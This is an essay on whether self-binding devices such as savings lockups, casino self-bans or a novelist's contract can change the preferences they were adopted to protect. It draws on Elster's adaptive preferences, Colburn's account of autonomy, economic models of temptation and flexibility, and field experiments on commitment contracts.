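# Whether binding precommitment can alter the preferences it was adopted to serve

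## Self-binding and what counts as a change of preference

Precommitment, or self-binding, is an act by which a person or an institution removes or delays some of its own later options, or makes them harder or more expensive to take, in order to affect what it will later choose. For example, savers lock money away until December, and drinkers hand over their car keys at the start of the evening. Some political theorists also see constitutions as a form of self-binding. The practice is ancient, but systematic study of it is recent. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, calls a mid-1950s article by the economist Robert Strotz a pioneer work. Much of the later vocabulary comes from Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist who has discussed the subject in several books.

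*Ulysses Unbound* (Elster, 2000) points out that most people would rather have more money than less, more jobs to choose from and their rewards sooner. It therefore seems odd that anyone would bind themselves by giving up an option. The usual explanation is that the agent expects to misuse it. She has an aim now, expects to act against it later, and prevents this in advance. This explanation assumes that the binding protects the aim and otherwise leaves it alone. But a person who lives under a restriction for months or years may come to want different things because of it. She may lose her taste for what she gave up, want it more, or lose interest in the aim itself. In the last case, the binding has changed the preference that led her to adopt it, and it is no longer obvious whether her earlier or later wishes should decide if it was a good idea.

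### Why people bind themselves, and how

The standard example comes from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. On the advice of the enchantress Circe, he stops his rowers' ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. He hears the song and begs, and the crew rows on. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer's story the answer is fairly easy, because the song works only within earshot and Ulysses wants to get home both before he hears it and after the ship has passed. When a binding lasts for years, the person's preferences at the end may differ from those he had when he adopted it.

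Elster gives three main reasons for self-binding: passion, time-inconsistency and preference change. Passion covers the Sirens, and also the drinkers in Seneca's *On Anger* who ask friends to take them away from the feast because they know how they behave when drunk.

Time-inconsistency doesn't require strong feeling, because the passage of time alone can reverse an agent's ranking of two rewards. Elster (2007), in *Explaining Social Behavior*, illustrates this with hyperbolic discounting, using a rule under which one unit of benefit *t* periods ahead is worth 1/(1 + *t*) now. Suppose an agent can have a reward of 3 or wait three more periods for a reward of 10. Three periods before the small reward becomes available, she values the two at 0.75 and about 1.43, and sincerely plans to wait. When the small reward becomes available, it is worth 3 and the large one only 10/4, or 2.5, so she takes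 the small one.

In the case of preference change, the agent foresees that her values will shift and tries to act before they do. Something close to this happened in Belgium after the Second World War. Many Belgians remembered how the previous war had ended and expected the public to become indifferent to punishing collaborators, so they wanted the trials held quickly.

Not every foreseeable change of mood gives a reason to bind oneself. Schelling contrasts two hotel guests who both know they will want to watch the late film. One makes sure the room has a television, while the other asks for a room without one and would even pay extra for it. The first guest plans to satisfy his later preference, but the second wants to keep himself from acting on it. Schelling writes of cases like the second, "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences."

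Elster describes five devices. The simplest is to remove the option, as a Christmas savings club does by not letting members withdraw money early. A saver can instead make the tempting choice more costly by using an account that charges a penalty for early withdrawal. A person can also reward the better choice. In theory, a gym member could pay twice the normal fee up front and get a fraction back at each visit. A drinker can impose a delay by keeping his liquor in a safe with a timer. Finally, a person can avoid the cue that sets off the craving, as some diners do by choosing a restaurant where no waiter wheels a dessert trolley past the table.

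Avoiding cues is somewhat different from other forms of self-binding. A penalty or a timed safe changes what a person can do about a craving but not the craving itself, whereas a diner who never sees the dessert trolley may never feel the craving. Elster gives a starker example of the same difference. A dieter can have his jaws wired, which limits what he can eat, or take a pill that dulls his appetite, which changes what he wants. Some self-binding is therefore meant to change a preference, but only the preference that threatens the plan.

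He reserves the word precommitment for changes in the outside world that the agent cannot undo instantly and without loss or effort. A resolution does not qualify, and even a hired helper may be too weak. Samuel Coleridge paid a man to keep him out of druggists' shops by force, then told the man there was an emergency and threatened to sue him for assault.

It is harder to persuade an organisation to release someone from a commitment. At a cocaine addiction centre in Denver, doctors could write a letter to the state medical board confessing to drug use and asking to lose their licence, which would be sent automatically if they tested positive. They could leave the arrangement with two weeks' notice. Many gave notice, but according to Elster, all of them withdrew it before the two weeks were up. Their wish to leave may well have been sincere each time, but it did not last, which is a good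 reason not to infer a changed preference from a single request for release.

People also bind themselves to influence a rival, which Elster (2003) discusses as strategic precommitment in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*. A commander may burn the bridge behind his troops to show the enemy that they cannot retreat. He may also burn it because he fears that he will lose his own nerve. Only the strategic purpose requires the enemy to know that the bridge is gone.

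Some arrangements serve both purposes. In a "covenant marriage", which three American states offer, a couple must typically live apart for two years before divorcing, compared with a normal wait of six months. Elster presumes that the under 1 per cent of couples who choose it want both to signal their commitment to each other and to guard against passing temptations. Whether a binding changes the aim behind it is a question for either purpose, but it is easiest to see where no rival is involved.

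### Basic and derived preferences

To prefer one thing to another is to want it more, but what it takes to have a preference is disputed. Many economists have treated preference as shorthand for behaviour. On this view, a person prefers tea to coffee if she never picks coffee when she could have had tea. Strohmaier and Messerli (2024), in *Preference Change*, take a preference to be a state of mind that helps to cause the choice and can therefore explain it. Questions about binding need this mental definition, because Ulysses, tied to the mast, cannot choose between home and the Sirens, and on the behavioural definition nobody can find out which he prefers until he is untied.

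A basic preference is a preference for something for its own sake, while a derived preference depends on beliefs about what the thing leads to. Strohmaier and Messerli, who call basic preferences "fundamental", illustrate the difference with two lottery tickets. A person who has to pick one has no reason to prefer either. If she learns that the left-hand ticket is the winner, she strongly prefers that one. This new preference derives from the news and her existing wish to win, which has not changed. One way to find a person's basic preferences is to keep asking why she wants something until she can only answer that she does.

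A preference can be both basic and derived. A citizen may favour democracy because she thinks it curbs corruption and also favour it for itself, so that she would keep the preference if she lost the belief. People adopt a binding as a means to something, so it matters whether they also start to value it for itself.

The other complication is that news can change a basic preference without providing a reason for the change. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who reads in a letter that someone he loves has died, and who loses his taste for company. The shock has changed what he likes, though he has learned nothing that makes parties worse as a means to anything. When a preference changes after someone learns something, one therefore has to ask whether the information justifies the new preference or merely caused it.

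### What a change of basic preference can be mistaken for

Suppose someone has lived under a binding precommitment for a year and now talks or acts differently. She may want different things for their own sake, but the change could also come from a new belief, a new disincentive, or a new choice based on the same preferences.

A new belief is the easiest of these to check. Since 1996 Missouri has let compulsive gamblers ban themselves for life from its casino riverboats. A gambler on the list might work out during her first year away how much she used to lose, and stop wanting to gamble as a result. If she later discovers that she got the figure badly wrong and wants to gamble again, her new attitude depended on that belief, so the change was in a derived preference.

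Bindings that work by deterrence need a different test, which is to remove the deterrent and see what the person chooses. Some former alcoholics take disulfiram, a drug that makes them violently ill if they drink. A man on disulfiram who turns down a glass may want it as much as ever. If he stops taking it and pours himself a whisky once it has worn off, the drug had changed only the consequences of drinking. Some deterrents outlast the binding, however. A person who has been away from a trade for years has lost skills and contacts, and her reluctance to return may reflect the effort of recovering them more than any loss of interest.

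The hardest mistake to spot is taking a new choice for a new preference when the preferences haven't changed, because the person may have learned nothing and may face no penalty. Elster describes being tempted, when cycling home uphill from campus, to get off and walk, just for today. He kept pedalling by telling himself that if he walked today he would walk every day.

The discounting rule shows how such a thought can work. Suppose an agent faces the choice between 3 now and 10 three periods later twice, six periods apart. Taken singly, the small reward is worth more, 3 against 2.5, as before. Taken as a pair, the two small rewards are worth about 3.43 at the outset and the two large ones 3.5, so she now prefers to wait both times. Her tastes and impatience have not changed; she has only grouped the options differently. A binding that removes options, or makes a person decide earlier, can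 shift her choice in a similar way. To detect this, one has to offer her the original options again, one at a time and with the same timing.

A fair test therefore requires lifting the restriction, restoring the old costs, making sure that she believes the same relevant facts as before, and offering her the old choice in its old form. If she still chooses differently, and continues to do so after the first weeks of freedom, a change of basic preference becomes the best explanation. Because tastes also drift with age, showing that the binding caused the change requires a comparison, most usefully with similar people who gave up the same thing while remaining free to go back to it.

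Even a clean result would not persuade everyone that preferences had changed. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that it is better to explain apparent changes of taste without assuming that tastes change. On their account, the heroin addict has a constant taste for euphoria, but past use means he needs more heroin to produce the same amount of it. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that many models can fit the same behaviour, and that this one ignores what we know about heroin, which acts on the brain and so plausibly on preferences. Their reply seems right, and it suggests that good evidence would combine a lasting difference in choice after the restriction ends with a known process by which the restriction could have produced it.

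### A novelist gives up journalism

Schelling repeats a story that the critic George Steiner told about Georg Lukács, the Hungarian radical. When Steiner stood speechless before the shelves of Lukács's published works, Lukács told him that getting work done was easy under house arrest. The Hungarian authorities confined Lukács without asking what he wanted, but a writer might arrange a milder confinement for herself.

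Suppose a novelist lives by paid journalism, but commissions keep taking up the hours she needs for her half-written novel, which matters more to her. She signs an agreement that bars her from paid journalism for three years. When she signs, her wish to finish the book is basic. Her liking for journalism is partly basic, because she enjoys the work, and partly derived, because it pays the rent. She wants to stay away from journalism only as a way to get the book written, so that wish is wholly derived.

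Over the three years she might, for example, stop missing journalism. Perhaps her desires would have shrunk to fit what she can have, as in the fable of the fox and the sour grapes, on which Elster based a theory. This could be a real change in a basic preference, and it would pass the test if she turned down easy, well-paid commissions after the agreement ended. But it would not alter her aim, and it would make the restriction easier to bear.

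Or she might crave journalism more than she did when she was free to do it. Like Ulysses at the mast, she might plead with her publisher to release her. The three years would be more unpleasant than she had expected, and a weaker agreement might not hold. Yet she would still want the novel finished, and if someone asked her in a calm moment what the restriction was for, she would give the same answer as on the day she signed.

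It is different if she comes to value abstinence for itself and begins to think of herself as a writer who does not do journalism. This would show in a case where keeping the rule would make the book worse. Suppose her publisher is willing to waive the agreement for one commission, from a magazine that would pay her to spend a month in the city where the novel is set. When she signed the agreement, she would have gladly taken such a commission. If she now refuses, knowing that the trip would improve the book, she is accepting a worse novel to keep the restriction. She still has her original aim, but the binding has created another that competes with it.

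She might also stop caring about the novel, but a writer in her third year can sound indifferent for many other reasons. She may have decided that the draft is bad, which is a belief that an editor she trusts might correct. She may be exhausted or short of money, which makes the book harder to finish. But if the editor praises the draft, the money arrives, she has rested, and she still does not mind whether anyone ever finishes the book, then she no longer has the aim that the agreement was meant to serve. The agreement still keeps her from work she enjoys, for the sake of a finished novel she no longer wants.

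## What Elster argued, and what has to be added to it

Elster wrote at length about self-binding and about people whose desires change because they have few options. He usually discussed the two separately, but connected them in a short 1983 passage on marriage.

### Binding against a foreseen change of mind

Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) presents self-binding as a sensible technique for people who know their will is weak. According to Rothwell's *Ulysses Rebound* (2025), Elster's purpose was to show that someone who needs such indirect methods can still be rational. Elster's book has a section on endogenous preferences, meaning preferences that depend on the choices or options people use them to judge.

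A foreseen change of preference is awkward for the orthodox theory of rational choice. Verbeek (2007) considers a Ulysses who can still reason near the Sirens but whose strongest preference is now to go to them. The orthodox theory implies that it would be rational for him to go, because that would satisfy his strongest preference at the time. Verbeek reports that Elster advises treating a foreseen change of preference like foreseen weakness of will and using a commitment device.

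This advice assumes the change will happen anyway. The temptations Elster describes in *Ulysses Unbound* also exist before any binding does. For example, a smoker wants to quit and a worker thinks he ought to save for old age, but both keep putting it off. By the time he wrote that book, Elster no longer thought self-binding was the essence of constitution-making, though he still applied the idea to individuals. His 2003 article discusses the traditional claim that precommitment is a cold decision made to forestall hot ones later. On that view, the binding does not help change what people want.

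### How options and desires affect each other

In chapter 9 of *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster starts from the everyday remark that somebody did the best he could, where "best" refers to the person's desires and "could" to his opportunities. He describes an action as the result of two filters. The first consists of physical, economic, legal and other constraints, and the actions that pass through it form the option set. The second selects one action from that set, normally the one the person most wants.

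A change in the first filter can alter behaviour without changing desire. When alcohol becomes much more expensive in wartime, people drink less, partly because they cannot afford to drink as they did before. The drop in drinking does not by itself show that they have lost their taste for alcohol.

Elster argues that desires and options can affect each other, which makes the filters harder to separate. Options shape desires because people may end up wanting most what they can get. He quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer on American democracy, who thought that slavery gave people "a sort of depraved taste for the cause of their afflictions". His remark is an outsider's impression and weak evidence of what enslaved people wanted.

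Elster calls the process adaptive preference formation. He had developed the idea in *Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983), mainly as an objection to utilitarian social choice, using La Fontaine's version of the fable. A starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them, and announces that they are too green. He believes they are sour because he is convinced that he cannot have them. In the later book, Elster classes the process as a form of dissonance reduction, or easing the discomfort of wanting what one cannot have. He claims that it leaves people with no preference for anything unavailable over the best available option.

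Desires also shape options, sometimes by accident. In one university department where Elster taught, visibly wanting to become chair ruined a person's chances. The effect can also be intentional, as in self-binding.

Elster uses separate diagrams to show desires influencing options and options influencing desires. Combined, they would describe a precommitment in which a desire leads someone to reduce her options, and the reduced options then change her desires. Whether this threatens the aim of the precommitment depends on which desires change.

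### When the preferred option disappears

In Elster's schematic example, an agent ranks four options, A, B, C and D, from best to worst, and then learns that A is unavailable. Suppose a magazine calls the novelist who has signed away paid journalism for three years, and she is tempted. At that moment she would most like to take the commission (A), then work on the novel (B), then teach evening classes (C), and last do nothing (D). The agreement rules out A.

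If her ranking stays as it was, she works on the novel and regrets not having the commission. If she adapts, the new ranking may be B, A, C, D, and she still works on the novel but no longer minds. Elster therefore asks whether adaptation affects behaviour at all, since nobody can choose an unavailable option. He allows that it may affect welfare, but is unsure whether for better or worse. It can bring peace of mind, but people who talk themselves out of a desire may also poison their own minds.

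She may also go further than she needs to and rank the options B, C, D, A. Elster's example is a man who, after beautiful women turn him down, decides that their narcissism makes them the least desirable partners. The order of his remaining options does not change.

With the ranking C, B, A, D, the agent instead chooses C. Elster calls this overadaptation and credits the idea to the historian Paul Veyne. He illustrates it with Tocqueville's remark that the Frenchman "goes beyond the spirit of servitude as soon as he has entered it", and adds that it is more likely a general tendency in many status societies. For the novelist, overadaptation would mean that after losing journalism as an option, she also stops preferring the novel to teaching.

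The table shows what she would do under each ranking, assuming that the ranking persists if the agreement ends.

| Ranking once A is unavailable | Choice while A is unavailable | Choice if A comes back |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (no adaptation) | B | A |
| B, A, C, D (adaptation) | B | B |
| B, C, D, A (A falls to the bottom) | B | B |
| C, B, A, D (overadaptation) | C | C |

Only overadaptation changes what she does while the agreement is in force. If she merely stops liking journalism, no one can tell from her conduct until the agreement ends.

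Overadaptation also conflicts with an assumption built into much of the theory of choice. In *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, a long review of Elster's early work, Mongin (1991) explains that economists normally treat preferences and the set of feasible options as independent. Someone's preference between two things should therefore not depend on whether a third is possible. Signing removed only journalism from the novelist's options. She can still write or teach, yet her preference between the two has reversed.

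If the novelist, like the fox, only comes to think less of what she cannot have, her aim is safe. It is at risk only if she comes to value her remaining options differently. The fable alone therefore cannot support the worry that binding herself may change the aim she did it for.

Even if she reversed her ranking of writing and teaching, that alone would not show that her basic preferences had changed. The letters stand for actions, and a low opinion of the draft or a shortage of money could also change how she ranks those actions.

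### The argument in four steps

The thought that a binding may alter its own purpose can now be set out as an argument:

1. A person has an aim and binds herself in order to protect it.
2. The binding makes her option set smaller.
3. A smaller option set can change what a person wants.
4. The wants that change can include the aim for which she bound herself.

It follows only that a binding can alter the preference it was meant to serve. The argument needs the fourth premise because, without it, the wants that change might not include that preference.

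Elster clearly holds that people bind themselves to protect their aims. Many bindings shrink people's options, but by his own definitions not all do. Elster says in the 2007 chapter that a law narrows the opportunity set only where it makes an action impossible. A law that makes the action more costly belongs to the second filter. By this standard, a savings account with a penalty for early withdrawal does not shrink the saver's option set. For bindings of that kind, the argument also needs the claim that costs can change desires too.

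What the person believes also matters. Elster assumes for simplicity that people know which options they have, but the fox changes his mind because he is convinced that he cannot have the grapes. If the doctors at the Denver addiction centre felt that they could always give two weeks' notice, they may not have regarded cocaine as unavailable, and so may not have adapted to its absence.

The third premise is Elster's theory of adaptive preferences, which he distinguishes from precommitment in *Sour Grapes*. Mongin explains that a person who precommits changes her feasible options but not her preferences, whereas in adaptation her preferences change. He adds that the distinction is simple in principle but often hard to apply, because someone who deliberately reduces her options can unintentionally cause her preferences to adapt.

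Elster's example of this is marriage. A couple may marry partly to make it harder to leave each other on impulse, and their feelings may then adjust to the difficulty of leaving. This passage combines the first three premises with part of the fourth. Elster worries that the restriction may come to shape the preferences behind it, in the sense that they would have changed without it. The couple still want to stay together, but perhaps only because they are married.

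In such a case, marriage has changed why two people want to stay together, but they wanted to before and still do, so an observer would see no change. The effect would show only in a comparison with similar couples who had never married, or if the couple's feelings cooled once leaving became easy.

The possibility that the aim itself fades is a reconstruction that applies Elster's general account of overadaptation to limits people set for themselves. His premises allow this because they do not restrict adaptation to the option that has been removed. But they do not show how often it happens, and his examples of overadaptation are remarks about national character and social rank rather than studies of people who bound themselves.

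### Whether a chosen limit can work unnoticed

A more basic difficulty is that, on Elster's account, the agent's preferences adapt without his knowing it, as the fox's do. Someone who binds herself knows that the limit is there and why, because she put it there. It is therefore fair to ask whether preferences can adapt in this way to a limit that a person has chosen knowingly.

Ben Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) gives the most precise account of what has to stay hidden. Colburn agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences threaten autonomy, but thinks Elster neither explains why nor properly separates them from character planning, the deliberate shaping of one's own desires. For example, a person who knows she will always be poor might set out to cultivate a taste for cheap food. Adaptive preference formation and character planning both move desires towards what is available,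 but Elster regards only the first, which is unconscious, as a threat to autonomy.

Colburn finds in Elster's work three ways to distinguish adaptation from deliberate changes in preference, and rejects them all. One is that adaptation is "purely causal", but deliberate changes also have causes. Another is that adaptation is unconscious, but people also become hungry or sleepy unconsciously, and it would be odd to regard every desire to eat as a failure of autonomy.

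Elster also suggests that drives produce adaptive preferences, while character planning comes from a person's preferences about her own preferences. Colburn answers with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman raised to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, and wishes she did not have such disobedient desires. That wish may itself be an adaptation to a society that offered her little else. Similarly, if the novelist comes to approve of being a writer who never does journalism, her approval may be another effect of the agreement.

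Colburn's own test is whether the influence on a person is covert, meaning that it explains her preference only so long as she does not know that it does. He borrows the example of a cinema that flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. The audience want ice cream at the interval and suppose that they want it for its taste. Similarly, the fox could not go on believing that the grapes were sour if he saw that he believed it only because he could not reach them. For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, and people under covert influence have not fully decided for themselves. Character planning does not have this defect because it is open.

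If Colburn is right, adaptation might seem impossible for someone who binds herself with full knowledge. Because she knows about the limit, nothing would be hidden from her, and she could see any later change in her desires happening and accept or resist it.

The best reply is that knowing about a limit is different from knowing how it has affected one's judgement. The fox knows that he cannot reach the grapes, but he does not realise that this is why he thinks them sour. Likewise, the novelist may remember every clause of her agreement and sincerely tell her friends that magazine work is shallow, without noticing that she began to think so only after she could no longer do it. Her explanation of her opinion would then be wrong in the way that Colburn describes, even though she chose the limit knowingly.

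Colburn accepts that someone can deliberately choose a process that then changes his desires without his noticing. In a footnote he imagines a person who has tried and failed to change his own desires, and who lets an expert change them by covert methods. On Mongin's reading, Elster's married couple are in much the same position, except that they did not intend their feelings to adapt.

This reply shows that people can adapt their preferences to a limit they chose, but this may be less common than adapting to an imposed one, for two reasons. First, a person who knows about sour grapes may notice the effect in herself. Colburn says that if the cinema audience learned about the advertisements, they would either find independent reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the desire. The novelist could do the same with her new contempt for magazines, although people who know about a bias often miss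 it in themselves. Second, she needs less consolation than the fox, because she can tell herself that she gave up journalism for a book, while he simply failed to reach the grapes. Experiments would be needed to show whether having such a reason protects people from this effect.

She might have signed the agreement partly to lose her taste for journalism. Mongin discusses a soldier who asks to be sent to the front, and who may hope that combat will make him braver. If so, he is using adaptation for character planning, and the change is part of his aim. The problem would arise if he changed more than he had planned, and became indifferent to other people's suffering as well as to danger.

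According to Colburn, Elster held that unconscious adaptation tends to overshoot in this way, while someone who plans her character can fit her wants exactly to her possibilities. If so, the greatest risk to a self-binder's aim comes from the part of the change she did not plan. But Mongin points out that Elster's conjecture lacks a test, and that the soldier's case could not provide one because it mixes deliberate and unconscious change. Many long bindings would mix the two as well. Deliberate change can also be harmful. Colburn cites David Zimmerman's worry about people with very few options who set out to get rid of any desire that makes them unhappy.

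A binding can also change what someone wants without any hidden adaptation to what she has lost. Tocqueville believed that slavery both kept white Southerners from making their fortunes and, by associating work with slaves, stopped them from wanting to. Elster uses this to show how one institution can affect both options and desires. The novelist's agreement might also do both. It rules out journalism, but it also gives her three years alone at a desk, and the solitude might make her tire of the novel.

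Mongin criticises Elster for not separating these possibilities early enough. One of Elster's examples is a man who wants to be in Paris when he is in London, and in London when he is in Paris. He can travel to either city at any time, so his preference depends on where he is, not on what is available to him. For the novelist, the useful comparison is a writer who spent the same three years at home, working full-time on a novel, but had signed nothing. If both lost interest in their books, the more likely cause would be how they had lived. The agreement might still have contributed by keeping the novelist at her desk, but the third premise would have the wrong mechanism, since the smaller set of options would not itself have changed what she wanted.

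## Models in which binding changes the choice but not the preferences

Economists have models of self-binding in which a restriction can change what a person does and how well she fares but leaves her preferences unchanged. If these models explain why people bind themselves and how they behave afterwards, there is no need to assume that having fewer options changes what a person wants.

### Planning around a later choice

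Strotz's article from the mid-1950s is the usual starting point. According to Gul and Pesendorfer's *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), Strotz gave the agent a different utility function in each period, so the agent scores the same outcomes differently over time. An agent who foresees this rules out any plan he would later abandon. The task, in Strotz's words, is to "find the best plan among those he will actually follow".

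The agent who had to choose between a reward of 3 and a later reward of 10 would like to wait for the 10, but she knows that she will take the 3 when it comes. Three periods before the 3 is due, a device that removes it raises the value of her prospects from 0.75 to about 1.43.

In this model, the agent's preferences change only because time passes. When the small reward arrives, she wants it just as much with the binding device as without it. The device affects only whether she can have it.

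### Temptation as a cost

Gul and Pesendorfer, two economists at Princeton, go further and do without any change of preference. Their agent first chooses a menu, which is a set of options, and later chooses one option from it. In the standard theory an extra option can never hurt, because the agent can ignore it. In theirs it can, because ignoring a tempting option takes effort. The value of a menu A is

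U(A) = max over x in A of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in A of v(y)

Here u is how much the agent values an option on reflection, and v is how much it tempts her. She picks the option on the menu with the highest sum of u and v, a compromise between judgement and temptation. The formula then subtracts from that sum the v of the most tempting option available, whether or not she picks it. If the menu has only one option, the two v terms cancel, leaving only u.

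Suppose the novelist values working on the novel at 5 and journalism at 2, and that the strength of her temptation is 2 for journalism and 0 for the novel.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {novel} | 5 + 0 = 5 | 0 | 5 |
| {novel, journalism} | 5, from the novel (journalism gives 4) | 2 | 3 |
| {journalism} | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 | 2 |

She works on the novel when both options are open, just as she would under the agreement. Signing still makes her better off by 2, because she no longer has to resist the magazines. Neither u nor v changes, and in this case even her choice stays the same.

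A stronger temptation also changes her choice. If journalism tempts her by 4, its sum is 6 and the novel's is 5, so she takes the commission, and the menu with both options is worth 2. The agreement now gains her 3, and she writes the novel.

Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from the standard axioms of expected utility and one new assumption, called Set Betweenness. Under this assumption, if an agent likes one menu at least as much as another, the two menus combined must rank between them. This reflects the idea that only the most tempting option on a menu does any harm.

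In 2002 they knew of no experiment on self-control in this sense. The economist Séverine Toussaert later ran one, which is summarised in Dean's lecture slides, *Temptation and Self Control* (2022). She gave 120 people the tedious job of watching a four-digit number that kept changing and reporting it when prompted, and paid them $2 for each correct answer. They were tempted with a chance to read a story about an incredible event in someone's life, but doing so meant losing the pay for one of the five prompts. Beforehand, the participants ranked three menus: no story, the story, and a free choice between the two.

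About 36 per cent of participants put "no story" first, the free choice second and the story last, which is the novelist's ranking. Random answers would have produced that ranking about 8 per cent of the time. Only one of these 43 people guessed that someone with the same ranking would read the story if free to. They seem to have expected to resist the story but preferred not to have to. The share with this ranking fell to 23 per cent when Toussaert also took into account what people would pay for their preferred menus, so some of these preferences were weak. A further 7 per cent ranked the free choice below both of the others, which Set Betweenness rules out.

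Strotz's agent gains nothing from a restriction that leaves her behaviour unchanged. Someone with any spendable savings can undo the effect of a locked account by running those savings down. Strotz's agent would therefore accept a worse return on the locked account only if it held all her money, so the model predicts that people will own only locked assets or only spendable ones. For Gul and Pesendorfer's agent, each pound locked away reduces the temptation to spend, so she may want some of each. People who own houses or retirement accounts usually have bank accounts as well. This favours Gul and Pesendorfer's model only if people buy houses partly to tie up their money, and many buy them only to have somewhere to live.

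A cost of resistance can also explain what looks like sour grapes. In her second year, the novelist may say that she feels better without journalism. On Elster's theory, this would be because she now thinks less of journalism, but she may simply be enjoying the end of a daily struggle. The end of the agreement would help distinguish the two explanations. If only the struggle had stopped, the first phone call from a magazine should start it again, and she should want to renew the agreement.

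### The value of an open option

The models so far give no reason to keep an option that one does not now expect to want. David Kreps, another economist, supplied one in 1979. In the version that Dean sets out, the agent chooses a menu before she knows what her circumstances will be, and chooses from it afterwards. The value of menu A is

U(A) = sum over s of μ(s) × max over x in A of u(x, s)

where μ(s) is the probability of circumstance s, and u(x, s) is what option x is worth in it. An extra option can only raise this value, since she takes it when it is best and otherwise leaves it alone.

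Both effects matter to the novelist. Suppose her advance falls through with probability *p*. If it does, she will worry about the rent, and an hour on the novel will be worth only 1 to her, while an hour of journalism will be worth 4. Under the agreement, her expected value is 5 − 4*p*. If she stays free, she gets 3 when the advance comes through, as before, and 4 when it doesn't, because she then takes the commissions without a struggle. Her expected value is then 3 + *p*. She should sign if *p* is below 0.4 and stay free if it is higher.

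She might therefore sign in January and refuse the same agreement in June because her publisher has begun to look shaky, even though her tastes have not changed. A later refusal to be bound is poor evidence of a changed aim unless we also know what she expected each time.

An experiment by Dean and McNeill suggests that the wish for flexibility can be stronger than the wish for commitment. They offered people payment contracts for doing sums. One contract paid 20 cents for at least 20 sums, another paid 40 cents for at least 50, and a flexible contract offered both rates. Of 124 people, 35 per cent ranked the flexible contract as Kreps's model predicts for someone unsure what she will want, and only 6 per cent preferred to restrict themselves. People who had strictly preferred the flexible contract to the demanding one also made more use of it. When they had it, 37 per cent did the smaller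 number of sums, compared with 9 per cent of everyone else. But avoiding sums is not especially tempting when only a few cents are at stake, so the result is weak evidence about drink or gambling.

### Keeping the plan without being bound

A person can also keep to a plan while every option stays open. Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, describes tying oneself to the mast as external commitment, because the ropes, not any decision he makes at the time, explain why Ulysses stays on board. In internal commitment, the earlier decision is itself a reason for the later act. The philosopher Edward McClennen calls this resolute choice. When the time comes to act, a resolute person treats her earlier decision as a reason, perhaps a decisive one, to carry it out.

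Verbeek illustrates the need for resoluteness with a man who inherits his uncle's wine cellar just before his doctor tells him to stop drinking or die within the year. One more bottle will taste very good and make almost no difference to his health. Since the same is true every evening, a man who compares only the options ahead of him will empty the cellar, while a resolute man will decide once to stop drinking and keep to that decision.

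McClennen recommends resolute choice partly because people give up a lot when they bind themselves externally. If the novelist could rely on her own decision, she would finish the book in good times and could still take commissions if her advance fell through. But by Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, resolve without binding can leave her worse off than giving in. When journalism tempts her by 4, refusing it through determination alone leaves her with 5 − 4 = 1, while giving in leaves her with 2. Resolve could replace the agreement only if it also spared her the struggle. It might do so on the account in Verbeek (2007), *Rational Self-Commitment*, where plans resist reconsideration, usually without the planner thinking about whether to reconsider.

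The standard objection is that deciding to do something cannot create a reason to do it. If it could, people could make any act reasonable by first deciding to do it. Verbeek accepts that decisions sometimes do create reasons. He borrows the case of a mother with one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin, with heads for Peter and tails for Jane. If it lands tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane, although she could just as well have assigned the sides the other way round. The example is convincing, but it depends largely on fairness between the two children, which isn't at stake when a person alone decides whether to drink a bottle of wine.

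For the solitary case, Verbeek relies instead on the idea that a person may have grounds to distrust her later judgement. A man who expects to be talked into the pub on his way home can reasonably ignore the preference he will have at the door. But an 11-year-old boy who finds girls repellent, and has noticed that older boys come to like them, should not resolve to avoid girls for life, because he has no reason to think his judgement will be worse at 16.

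Resolute choice changes neither the options nor, on the face of it, the preferences. The philosopher David Gauthier, who developed a related idea about cooperation, distinguished it from changing either one. Resolute choice therefore makes it harder to test whether a preference has changed. A novelist who still refuses commissions after her agreement has ended may want them as much as ever and simply be keeping to a resolution. To find out, one would have to ask what she would do if she felt free to reconsider.

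### Whether people who sign want to be bound

If binding works as Strotz or Gul and Pesendorfer describe, the people who choose it should be those who expect trouble with temptation. Carrera, Royer and colleagues tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (working paper 2019, published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2022) with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between a guaranteed $80 and $80 only if they visited at least a set number of times in the next four weeks. The second offer can never pay more than the first, so its only attraction should be the pressure to exercise. Yet 64 per cent took it with a target of 8 visits, 49 per cent at 12 and 32 per cent at 16.

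The researchers then made the opposite offer, $80 only for staying below the target, and between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. Nearly half of the members who took a contract to go more often also took the contract to go less often at the same threshold. A wish to control one's future behaviour cannot explain both choices. Carrera and colleagues suggest that many people misjudge what such contracts are worth, or like saying yes to any offer. Carelessness does not seem to explain the results, since fewer than 2 per cent turned down free money in a check question and the members were unusually good with numbers.

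A second measure gave a better idea of who wanted help. Someone who expects to visit eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she would pay more, she presumably values the additional visits the dollar would lead her to make. By this measure, members did want to influence their own behavior, and valued each additional visit at $1.78 to $3.00 on average. But members who scored higher were hardly more likely to sign a contract. In the later waves of the study, some randomly chosen members learned how often they had actually been going and that people at their gym tended to overestimate this. This information raised their scores on the second measure and reduced take-up of contracts to exercise more by 8 percentage points.

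A member who knows her own weakness also knows that she may miss the target and lose the $80. Members predicted an average of 11.5 visits without any incentive, but actual attendance averaged 7.2. Carrera and colleagues estimate that the 12-visit contract left the people who took it about $19 worse off on average. People also make bad bargains of this kind when they risk their own savings. In the Philippine trial in *When Commitment Fails*, 55 per cent defaulted on plans they had designed themselves.

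When the researchers assigned the 12-visit contract at random, it added about 3.5 visits among members who had wanted it and 4 among those who had not. The financial incentive is enough to explain these increases without a new taste for exercise.

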